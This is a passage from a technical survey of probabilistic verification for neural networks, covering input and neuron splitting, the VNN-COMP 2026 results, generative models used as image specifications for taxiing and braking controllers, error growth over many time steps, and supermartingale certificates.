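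The number of inputs makes a big difference to which kind of split works:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved by splitting inputs | Solved by BaB-prob (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

These numbers have two limitations. First, computing the probability of a branch exactly can take a long time in high dimensions, so the software estimates it by random sampling. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all their results, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Second, small noise around one image is a much easier case than a latent variable with its full prior, because many ReLUs never switch under small noise, while a large share of them switch over the whole range of a prior.

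Boxes are still competitive when there are few inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use sampling to choose better boxes. Their algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples points in it, favouring those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these points. The tree's leaves are smaller boxes whose edges tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN certifies each of these boxes, so a bad sample can waste time but can't make the bounds wrong.

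On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, the method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. For the easiest network, it proved that the rule holds with probability at least 0.985. Plain halving of boxes didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. Wang and Tsiotras had solved 92% of the ACAS Xu questions with the same halving method, but they only had to decide whether a probability exceeded 0.95.

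The second test was a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs. The undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%. A result that leaves 65% undecided is correct but has almost no practical use. Network size can't be the reason, because this network is a third the size of the ACAS Xu ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

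### Why more latents cost more

Covering the range from −4 to 4 with boxes of width 0.25 takes 32 boxes for one latent, 32 × 32 for two, about 34 million for five, and about 10³⁰ for twenty. At a million boxes per second, certifying them all would take about half a minute for five latents and longer than the age of the universe for twenty.

Clever splitting helps because it doesn't divide large boxes that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. But it must still split the boxes along the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has only one dimension fewer than the space. With three latents and boxes of this width, a flat boundary passes through roughly a thousand boxes, and with twenty latents through about 10²⁸ or more. The tail probability also grows, though slowly: the chance that at least one of twenty latents lies beyond ±4 is 0.0013, twenty times the chance for one.

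Neuron splits don't depend directly on the number of latents, but each split can double the number of branches, and the hardness results for ReLU networks rule out any method that is always fast. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid both kinds of growth because v·z is a single normally distributed number however many latents there are, but their linear bound has to hold over one large box.

The most promising way to reduce the number of boxes may be to use the structure of the program around the network. If the braking program had nineteen more latents that affected other readings but not d, computing the prior probability of the hazard would still require boxes for z alone. A compiler that records which variables feed into which, as GenJAX does, makes it easy to check which latents affect d. The program's structure doesn't help when a decoder mixes all its latents in the first layer, as most decoders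 do.

### Exact integrals and average-case grids

Weighted model integration, the exact method that adds up integrals over linear pieces, treats the network and the specification as parts of one logical formula. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani give a small example in *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*. The variables x and y lie between 0 and 1, and x + y can't exceed 1 if a yes-or-no variable A is true. With the density they chose, the integral is 1/6 over the one region where A is true, and 1/24 and 1/3 over the two regions where A is false, for a total of 13/24. The probability of A is therefore 1/6 divided by 13/24, or 4/13.

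Such a formula can express a ReLU, a decision tree or a hand-written rule as an if-then-else, so the language can express much more than a limit on one output. For example, to check that a slipperier road never shortens the stopping distance, an engineer could put two copies of the braking program into one formula and ask how often the copy with the larger z has the smaller d. The paper has no experiments, and the computational burden of listing regions remains. Since most solvers only approximate a normal prior, a certified bound for the original program would also have to include the approximation error.

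In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) aim for average-case analysis instead of guarantees. Abstract interpretation is the general theory of running a program on sets of values instead of single values, and interval propagation is one example. Their version uses a grid in which each cell has a probability. Each layer moves a cell's centre to a new point, and the cell's whole probability moves with it. In one illustration, the grid reduces 490,000 points to 49 cells.

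The main example is a digit classifier with 887,530 parameters. Images are divided into 16 blocks, each entirely dark or entirely bright, which leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, images to run. The results show tendencies, such as that a bright top left corner makes the network more likely to answer "3". But hardly any real image consists of 16 uniform blocks, so we learn little about how the classifier treats actual handwriting.

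The braking program shows why a grid gives no bound. With cells of width 1 centred on whole numbers, the cell from 1.5 to 2.5 has its centre at z = 2, where d is exactly 4 and no hazard occurs. The whole cell is therefore counted as safe, and the estimate is 0.0062, about a quarter of the true value of 0.0228. Shifting every cell by half a unit happens to give the true value, but the output doesn't show which grid is accurate.

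### What worst-case verifiers can handle

Every box method relies on a worst-case check for each box, and these checks have become powerful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that competed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions (94%). It proved that the rule holds in 1,982 cases and found an input that breaks it in the other 1,182.

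The networks included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which the winner proved all 18 properties. It also solved 20 of 21 questions about systems that contain an image generator. But it proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. For traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, although the winner found counterexamples to 36. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the type of network, the width of the input range and how the network was trained.

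Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The tool with the most such answers, 955, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

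The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that a property always holds. Under the competition's rules, they accept the claim unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as verified, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the competition was unlikely to expose a mistake because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues mention, as a longer-term goal, proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs seem essential for a safety argument, because a single box wrongly labelled "safe" invalidates the upper bound on the hazard.

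Rounding is a subtler problem because the theory behind most verifiers uses real numbers, while networks run on floating-point numbers with limited precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a rule while another presented an acceptable counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly and require every counterexample to be run with the same reference software. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that in borderline cases the answer can still depend on how a computer carries out the arithmetic.

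Rounding usually changes probabilities only slightly. An error of 0.0001 in d would change the probability of the hazard by about 0.000005. But a proof must account for even a change that small, for instance by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its arithmetic, though only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that make large networks feasible.

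### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, looks for mechanistic estimates instead of certified bounds. These estimates are calculated from a network's weights, not from samples. They start from simplifying assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't, and improve as someone points out structure they ignored. ARC wants them to be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. They would be most valuable for events too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Because they don't come with a guarantee, they might scale to networks far too large for certified bounds.

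A crude estimate of this kind for the braking program carries only means and variances through the layers. The mean stopping distance is 1.71. Treating the two ReLUs as independent gives a standard deviation of 1.20, and a normal distribution with these values puts the hazard at 0.028, quite close to 0.0228. However, the ReLUs aren't independent, since both depend on z. Using the true standard deviation, 0.96, lowers the estimate to 0.0089.

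So describing the network more accurately made the estimate worse. The first estimate was close only because the errors from two false assumptions, independence and a normal distribution, cancelled. The normal assumption is false because half of all roads have d exactly equal to 1. ARC's research aims at much better estimators than this one, and an estimate that also used the shape of the distribution would regain the lost accuracy. But someone with only the two estimates, 0.028 and 0.0089, couldn't tell which was closer. The eighty interval boxes are crude, but they rule out 0.0089.

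## What has been proved about systems that include a learned generator?

A verifier that can bound one network's output can also bound the output of a second network that takes it as input. This is most useful for machines that steer by camera. Nobody can write a formula for all images that look like a runway, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a camera might record. Several groups have therefore trained a generative model to produce the images and proved properties of that model combined with the network that processes them.

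Suppose a generator G turns a state s and latents z into an image, and a controller C turns an image into an action. Then C(G(s, z)) is a single network with inputs s and z, and the image is one of its inner layers. A proof only has to cover a box of values for s and z, which has a handful of dimensions, instead of a set of images, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### A generator in place of a runway camera

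*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing records the runway, and software reduces each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network uses these pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

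To replace the camera, the team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. The generator takes p, θ and two latents meant to capture variation such as whether a centreline dash is in view. The 10,000 "real" images came from a flight simulator and show a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Because most verifiers required plain ReLU networks, the team then trained a simpler network to copy the generator.

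They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the equations of motion turned this range into a list of cells the aircraft might enter next. Following these lists gave two guarantees. An aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The method couldn't prove that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts near the edge pointing outwards, probably because it has no time to turn.

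Both guarantees hold for every setting of the latents in a box, so they depend on the choice of box but not on how often each image occurs. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latents between −1 and 1, but their first verification results revealed odd artefacts in images near the edges of that range. They then cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the possible latent settings. This seems reasonable if real cameras don't produce such artefacts, but it means they narrowed the theorem after seeing the first results.

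### Emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, added a braking problem in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A GAN turns the distance and four latents into a 32 × 32 image, and the controller brakes according to the image and the car's speed. Their method joins up to three control steps into one large network, which reduces the error that builds up between steps. On the taxiing problem, this shrank the final region around the centreline from 661 cells to 240. On the braking problem with grey images, the method left 38.7% of the cells undecided.

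Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all of these cells with a combination of methods, including one that works backwards from the crashes. The grid has 10,000 cells of distance and speed:

| Image source | Work | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
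| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New renderer, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes aren't caused by the network. Under full braking, this car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop in time in about 32% of the grid, and the verifier found crashes in about 35%.

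The complete result in the second row concerns a poor generator. Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with simulator frames held out from training, using a structural similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The GAN scored 0.449. Its images get the average brightness about right but lose the structure of the scene.

The paper's own renderer scored 0.713 on grey images and 0.823 on colour ones. It has about 30,000 parameters, compared with 430,000 and 3.86 million for the GANs. Its latents are physical quantities, such as the lighting, that the simulator recorded with each training image, so an engineer can read the latent box as a range of conditions, which they can't do with a GAN's noise. Labelled latents also avoid the rotation problem of unlabelled ones, because the training data fix what each latent means.

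The colour result is incomplete mainly because 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The published controller estimates distance with an attention network, which is hard to verify, so they had to replace it with a convolutional network. In ten GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with the attention network. However, the proof now covers a less accurate controller, whose distance estimates are off by an average of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

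### Learned changes to an image

A generator can also describe how an image might change. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes an original image as well as latents and returns an altered version, for example a foggier one. For an image x, the altered versions in their specification are

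G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ

Two other networks, μ and σ, compute the mean and spread of the latents for that image, and δ limits how far the latents can be from the mean. The property holds if a classifier correctly labels every altered version of the image.

The technical obstacle was the generator's last layer, which has a sigmoid for each output value: 784 for handwritten digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid stays curved however a verifier splits it. Wu and colleagues therefore used counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

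1. Replace each sigmoid with a region between two straight lines.
2. Look for a setting that breaks the rule in this simplified network. If there is none, the rule holds for the real network too.
3. If there is one, compare it with the true sigmoids. If it matches them all, it is a real counterexample.
4. Otherwise, add bounds made of two line segments that exclude the false counterexample, and return to step 2.

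In one test with digits, the largest δ that the method could prove averaged 0.157, compared with 0.139 for branch and bound without refinement. The average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

How much a classifier could tolerate depended heavily on the type of change. For each type, the next table gives the number of images, out of 100 that the classifier labelled correctly, for which the proof succeeded within 20 minutes:

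| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits: shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The proofs also showed differences that ordinary testing did not. Two classifiers trained with different methods labelled 78.7% and 79.5% of generated sheared digits correctly, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the test images for the first and 73.8% for the second.

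Despite the paper's title, computer code produced all the changes, including the fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers are smaller than popular ones and that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. The verification competition still uses their sheared digits, and Ladner and colleagues list 72 questions of this kind in it.

### Proofs about probabilities

The guarantees described so far cover every latent in a box. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) instead bounded probabilities, but only along a line. They drew a straight line between the latents for a photograph of a face and its mirror image. Decoding the points on this line gives a face that appears to turn from one side to the other. They asked how much of the line keeps each of 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", according to a second network that detects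 them.

A line has one dimension, so the ReLUs cut it into linear segments, as they do in the braking program. If the starting point is uniformly distributed along the line, each segment's probability is its share of the length. The number of segments can grow quickly from layer to layer, so the software replaces groups of short, neighbouring segments with boxes. A box keeps the total probability of its segments but not their exact positions. The software then adds up the probabilities to get a lower and an upper bound, counting boxes that straddle the decision boundary as undecided.

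The networks had nearly 100,000 neurons in total. On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, the gap between the average upper and lower bounds was less than 0.002, and each pair took under 30 seconds. A comparison of four generative models on the turning head showed that, in the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same for the whole turn. When the line added a moustache instead, 30 attributes stayed the same, and "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

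These bounds are extremely tight, but they apply to a single line, which has probability zero under the generator's distribution, and the researchers chose to spread probability evenly along it. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies along lines, after slightly retraining the generator so that each direction produces a separate kind of change.

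It can also be unclear which network caused a failure. If the "bald" label changes halfway through the turn, the detector may be wrong, or the decoder may have generated less hair. Mirman and colleagues point out that one can trust the generator and test the detector, do the reverse, or trust neither and test whether they agree. A competition benchmark from Cai's group tests this kind of agreement by joining the generator of braking scenes to a network that estimates distance, then checking whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The two networks were trained together, so they could agree on an image that no camera would record.

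A different approach uses the generator's whole distribution. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed testing a network on random pairs of inputs, and Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues developed the idea in 2020. A network f is probabilistically robust if, for a random pair x and x′ from a generative model, it is likely that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖

In the braking program, the stopping distance changes at most twice as fast as the slipperiness, so the condition always holds with k = 2. With k = 1, it fails for at least 12% of independent pairs, because that is how often both values fall between 0 and 1, where the slope is 2.

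The algorithm, described on ksarangmath's *prolip* page, takes a box of inputs and computes a lower bound on the box's probability under the generator and an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change inside the box. Mangal and colleagues assume that a good statistical model of the inputs can be built, which they find reasonable given the progress in generative models. The property is weak support for a safety argument, because a controller that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would satisfy it with k = 0.

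Proofs about probabilities also depend more heavily on the generator. The taxiing guarantee only requires that the generator can produce the right images, however rarely, whereas certified probabilities also depend on how often it produces them. If a generator draws perfectly realistic fog in 1% of images when the true figure is 10%, every certified probability is suspect.

### Why the proofs don't cover real images

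Katz and colleagues proved that the real aircraft will stay on the runway if every image equals G(s, z) for the aircraft's current state s and some z in the box. Almost no real camera image meets this condition, so the theorem does not establish that the aircraft will stay on the runway in practice. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and the slightest camera noise moves an image off that surface.

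A bound on the distance between real and generated images could extend the proof to real ones. Suppose every real image lies within a distance r of some image that the generator can produce for the same state, and the steering angle changes by at most L per unit of distance between images. Widening each steering range by L·r at both ends would then account for the real images. A verifier can bound L because it depends only on the controller, but r depends on the world and has to be measured.

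For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce. In the worst match for the generator they chose, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. However, they checked only the images the generator had learned from, which came from a simulator.

Even ideal measurements could leave many runs outside the proof. If 10,000 new camera images all fell within r of a generated one, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of images from the same source would lie further away. A braking run in the benchmark lasts 238 frames, so the chance that a run includes at least one such image could be as high as 7%. The proof would not apply to that run, although a single such image may do no harm.

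The distances may also be too large for verifiers. Akinwande and colleagues' new renderer has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 per pixel value on the simulator's held-out colour frames. The best verifier often failed to settle the competition's vision-transformer questions, which allow each value to change by only 1/255, or about 0.004. A different choice of latents might bring some frames closer, but probably not that close.

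The proofs also often cover only a small part of what the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues restricted their four latents to between −0.01 and 0.01. If the latents are standard normal, all four fall in that range about once in 250 million draws. Wu and colleagues measured δ in standard deviations, and a single normal latent falls within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean only 8% of the time. A proof for such a small box mostly covers one typical image per state, with slight variations.

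A bad generator can make a proof easier. Katz and colleagues trained a second, simplified generator that produced only views between the centreline dashes, although the training images included the dashes. A verifier using it would have had fewer kinds of image to check. If a network in the braking program learned to generate slipperiness from mild-winter data and never produced a z above 1.5, the stopping distance could never exceed 3.5. A verifier would correctly prove that the hazard is impossible in that model, but the hazard would still happen about once in 44 times on the roads described by the original program.

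Failures found with a learned generator carry over to the real world more easily than proofs do. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred in the real system. One realistic image that makes the car crash is enough to show a problem, and people can judge whether a camera might record that image. A proof of safety carries over only if the generator can produce every relevant image.

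### How a learned specification differs from a written one

Wu and colleagues reply that mismatches between specifications and reality are common in formal verification and often unavoidable. This is a good but limited reply. For example, the braking program assumes that slipperiness follows a bell curve, and the standard specification for image classifiers lets each pixel change slightly, which leaves out rain, dusk and skid marks. A generator trained on pictures of bad weather may well come closer than any formula to what a camera records. Cai and colleagues say that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, but they still see the method as an advance on simulation and testing alone.

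But people can see what a written specification omits. The rule "each pixel may change by at most 1/255" doesn't cover snow, and anyone who reads it can object or add another rule. The taxiing generator has 232,000 parameters, and reading them wouldn't show whether it can draw a centreline half covered by snow. Checking the training data wouldn't be enough either, since one of Katz's generators lost dashes that were in the data and the other produced artefacts at the edges of its latent range.

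One can still check a particular image by computing the closest match the generator can produce. This works only for images somebody has thought of and obtained, and the dangerous omissions are likely to be the ones nobody thought of. A failed proof comes with a counterexample that may expose a badly trained part of the generator, but a successful proof produces no image to inspect. Wu and colleagues therefore want people to check the changes a generator has learned as well as the counterexamples, much as verification teams in industry keep revising their specifications with the product's engineers.

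Physical latents let an engineer read part of the specification again. With the renderer of Akinwande and colleagues, the engineer can check whether the range of lighting is wide enough. The latents are also the renderer's only source of variation, so if none of them stands for dirt on the lens, the proof doesn't cover a dirty lens. The engineer still can't tell from the weights whether the renderer draws a dark road correctly or draws an obstacle at 20 metres as if it were at 25. Akinwande and colleagues tested this only on simulated frames, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the renderer to the camera it replaces.

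## Do the bounds survive many time steps?

The taxiing and braking proofs used learned images but hand-written equations of motion. In a fully learned world model, a network also predicts the next state. Simulating 50 steps means feeding the network's output back into it 50 times, so an error at one step carries over into all the later ones. A bound that is tight for one pass through the network can become too loose to be useful long before step 50.

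### How errors grow

A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose L is 1.1 and we know the starting state to within 0.01. After n steps the error can be as large as 0.01 × 1.1ⁿ, which is 0.026 after 10 steps and 1.17 after 50. Over the 238 frames of a run in the braking benchmark, the bound would reach 71 million.

Each step can also add an error of its own, for instance because bound propagation overestimates the range of the output. If the starting error is e₀ and each step adds at most e, the error after n steps is at most

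Lⁿ·e₀ + e·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With e₀ and e both at 0.01, this comes to 12.8 after 50 steps, and the fresh errors account for more than 90% of it. If L were 0.9, the error would never exceed 0.1. Whether the network stretches or shrinks distances therefore matters more than precision. With L at 1.1, halving both errors delays reaching a given total error by only about seven steps.

These are worst cases, and few pairs of states move apart by the full factor at every step. But interval boxes can grow even when all distances shrink. Suppose a transition moves every point in a two-dimensional state space 20% closer to the origin and rotates it by 22.5 degrees. The set of possible states shrinks, but a tilted square needs a larger upright box to hold it, so each box is 4.5% wider than the last. After 50 steps the box is nine times as wide as at the start, while the true set is 70,000 times smaller.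 Treating several steps as one large network, as the braking proofs did with three, reduces this effect but makes the network much deeper.

Many world models also add normally distributed noise at each step. As with normal latents, this makes a worst-case range uninformative, so a useful bound has to be on probabilities.

### Dividing the state space into cells

One remedy is to replace the continuous state with a finite list of cells. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, study systems in which the next state is a network's output plus normal noise, with a separate network for each action a controller can choose. Their method works like this:

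1. Divide the safe region into boxes, and treat everything outside it as one extra cell that the state never leaves.
2. For each box and action, use linear bounds to find a region that contains the network's output for every state in the box.
3. For each pair of cells, compute the lowest and highest probability of moving from one to the other, given that region.
4. Choose actions that give the best chance of meeting the specification, assuming that an adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

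The finite model is an interval Markov decision process. Step 3 is easy because the noise follows a bell curve. The probability of landing in a box is highest when the centre of the curve is as close as possible to the centre of the box, and lowest when it is as far away as possible. Adams and colleagues prove that the original system's probability of meeting the specification lies between the two bounds from the finite model.

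For example, suppose the state is a car's speed and anything above 10.6 is unsafe. If the network maps every speed in a cell to between 10.0 and 10.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the next speed is unsafe with probability between 0.001 and 0.023. If these probability bounds held for every safe cell, the chance of an unsafe speed within 50 steps would be between 7% and 68%. The network's stretching affects only one step at a time here, because each step starts again from whole cells. The gap between the bounds still widens with time.

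Smaller cells narrow the gap, as smaller boxes do for a single pass. Adams and colleagues begin with a coarse grid and split only the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. In one test, a car had to pass an obstacle and reach a destination. The final model had about 10,000 cells, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid of its smallest cells would need, and the whole process took 36 minutes. Another test, in which a system had to visit two destinations while avoiding an obstacle, used 1,500 cells and took about a minute.

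Each action has an interval for every pair of cells, so the number of intervals grows with the square of the number of cells. The largest model in the paper has about 15,000 cells, which gives about 225 million pairs for each action. More recent work, such as *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), looks for tighter abstractions than intervals.

### When the weights are uncertain too

A Bayesian neural network has random weights, so the randomness in a transition comes from both the noise and the weights. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) bound the probability that a controller reaches a goal region within a time limit without entering an unsafe region.

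The method calculates backwards from the last step, where cells in the goal have probability 1 and all others have probability 0. For a cell one step earlier, it samples weight settings from the posterior and widens each into a small box. Interval propagation then checks whether every state in the cell, combined with every weight setting in the box and any moderate noise, leads to cells with a high enough proven probability. The posterior probability of the boxes that pass gives a lower bound for the cell, and the calculation moves back another step. Weight settings outside every box count as failures, so too few samples can only make the bound lower.

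Restricting the noise lowers the bound at each step. In the experiments, the allowed range covers 99% of the noise in each dimension, so for a state with four dimensions, each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and ten steps multiply it by at most 0.67. A wider range would lose less probability but make the intervals looser.

The extended version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), tested the method on a point mass that has to steer around obstacles within 50 steps. In the hardest layout, a zigzag of five triangles, an ordinary learned controller succeeded in 82% of simulated runs, but the average proven probability of success was only 0.19, and for 81% of the starting cells the method could prove nothing. Wicker and colleagues then chose the action in each cell that maximised the bound. The new controller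 succeeded in every simulated run, and the average proven probability rose to 0.71. Much of the original gap between simulated and proven success therefore came from a controller that was hard to verify, though the crude method of proof also contributed.

A higher bound can result from an overconfident posterior, which makes a system look easier to certify, much as a poor image generator can. On another layout, the average proven probability for the ordinary controller was 0.40 when variational inference supplied the posterior over the weights, but 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method. Wicker and colleagues point out that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty.

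The model also draws new weights at every step, which Wicker and colleagues describe as common practice. In reality, the laws are uncertain but stay the same throughout a run. Suppose the posterior puts 1% probability on weights for which the brakes barely work, and a car crashes only if its brakes barely work for ten steps in a row. If the weights stay fixed, 1% of runs end in a crash. If they are redrawn at every step, the chance of ten bad draws in a row is 10⁻²⁰. A certificate for the model with redrawn weights would therefore badly understate the risk when the weights are fixed.

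### Propagating whole distributions

One can also approximate the distribution of the state at each step, instead of tracking cells, and prove a bound on the error. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) measures this error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

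Their method divides the state space into regions and moves all of a region's probability to one representative point. The transition maps each point to a new one, and normal noise turns that into a bell curve. The result is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, which becomes the starting point for the next step. The error from each step is at most

Σ (probability of the region) × (largest total variation between the bell curve from the representative point and the curve from any other point in the region)

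These errors add up over time but don't compound. Applying the same random transition to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them, so no step amplifies the error carried over from earlier steps.

The method needs enough noise. If two states in a region have next states 0.1 apart, the total variation between their bell curves is 0.04 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.38 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and almost 1 when it is 0.01, because such narrow curves barely overlap. Smaller regions help but make the mixtures larger. For a car model with three state variables, the bound was 3% after one step and 20% after five. A uniform grid of the same size gave a bound of 99% after the first step.

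Figueiredo and colleagues also used the method to bound the chance of being in an unsafe region at each of ten steps. At the sixth step, the system was in the region in 38.0% of simulated runs, close to the proven upper limit of 42.1%. But each limit covers only one step. Adding up all ten is the simplest way to cover the whole run, but the total is 115%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Using cells avoids this problem because the finite model can mark a run as failed once it enters the unsafe region.

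Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, write that total variation bounds generally become uninformative after a few steps. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Their method also allows for uncertainty about the noise itself. If the true noise distribution is within θ of the assumed one, and moving probability to representative points costs at most ε, the proven distance r follows

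r(next) ≤ θ + L·(r + ε)

This is the same kind of recursion as the one for simple errors. If L is below 1, r settles at or below (θ + L·ε)/(1 − L), however many steps the program runs.

Adams and colleagues' results closely match the formula. One test system moves every point 20% closer to the origin at each step, so the formula predicts that any increase in θ raises the final distance by about five times as much. Raising θ from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the distance after 20 steps from 0.099 to 0.544. For a neural network trained to imitate a pendulum, the same change raised it from 0.61 to 2.49, an increase of about 21 times the change in θ. The formula would give that increase over 20 steps if the proven L were about 1.004. They attribute the growth to the difficulty of computing tight stretching limits for networks.

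A small Wasserstein distance guarantees that the two distributions have similar averages, but it doesn't directly limit the probability of a crash. Two narrow bell curves just on either side of a safety limit are very close in this distance, but one puts almost all its probability on safe states and the other on unsafe ones. Adding a safety margin m around the unsafe region can fix this. The version of the distance in these experiments averages squared distances, so if the distance is no more than r, at most r²/m² of the probability can lie more than m away from where the approximation puts it. With the pendulum's best noise settings, r was about 0.42, so reducing this fraction to 1% would require a margin of 4.2. The pendulum starts only 2.2 from the origin, so such a margin would cover almost everything.

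### One function for every step

A certificate avoids following the system through time at all. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use a rule with three conditions on a function V of the state:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

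If all three hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. Such a function is usually called a supermartingale, and control engineers call closely related functions barrier certificates.

For example, suppose a number starts at 0 and at each step goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 or down by 1 with probability 0.6. States of 10 and above are unsafe. Take V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10), which is always positive and is at least 1 in the unsafe states. The average after one step is

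0.4 × 1.5·V(x) + 0.6 × V(x)/1.5 = 0.6·V(x) + 0.4·V(x) = V(x)

So V doesn't rise on average, and the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most V(0) = 1.5⁻¹⁰, or 0.017.

We can see why the rule works by freezing each of a huge number of runs when it first reaches 10. The average of V over all the runs starts at 0.017 and never rises. V is at least 1 for each frozen run and at least 0 for the others, so at most 1.7% of the runs can ever be frozen. For this walk, the bound equals the exact probability.

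With a learned transition, we may know the probabilities only approximately. If the chance of going up were 0.41, this V would rise slightly on average, and the proof would fail. But the function 1.4^(x − 10) meets the conditions whenever the chance of going up is at most 0.416, even if that chance varies from step to step, and with it we can still prove a limit of 0.035.

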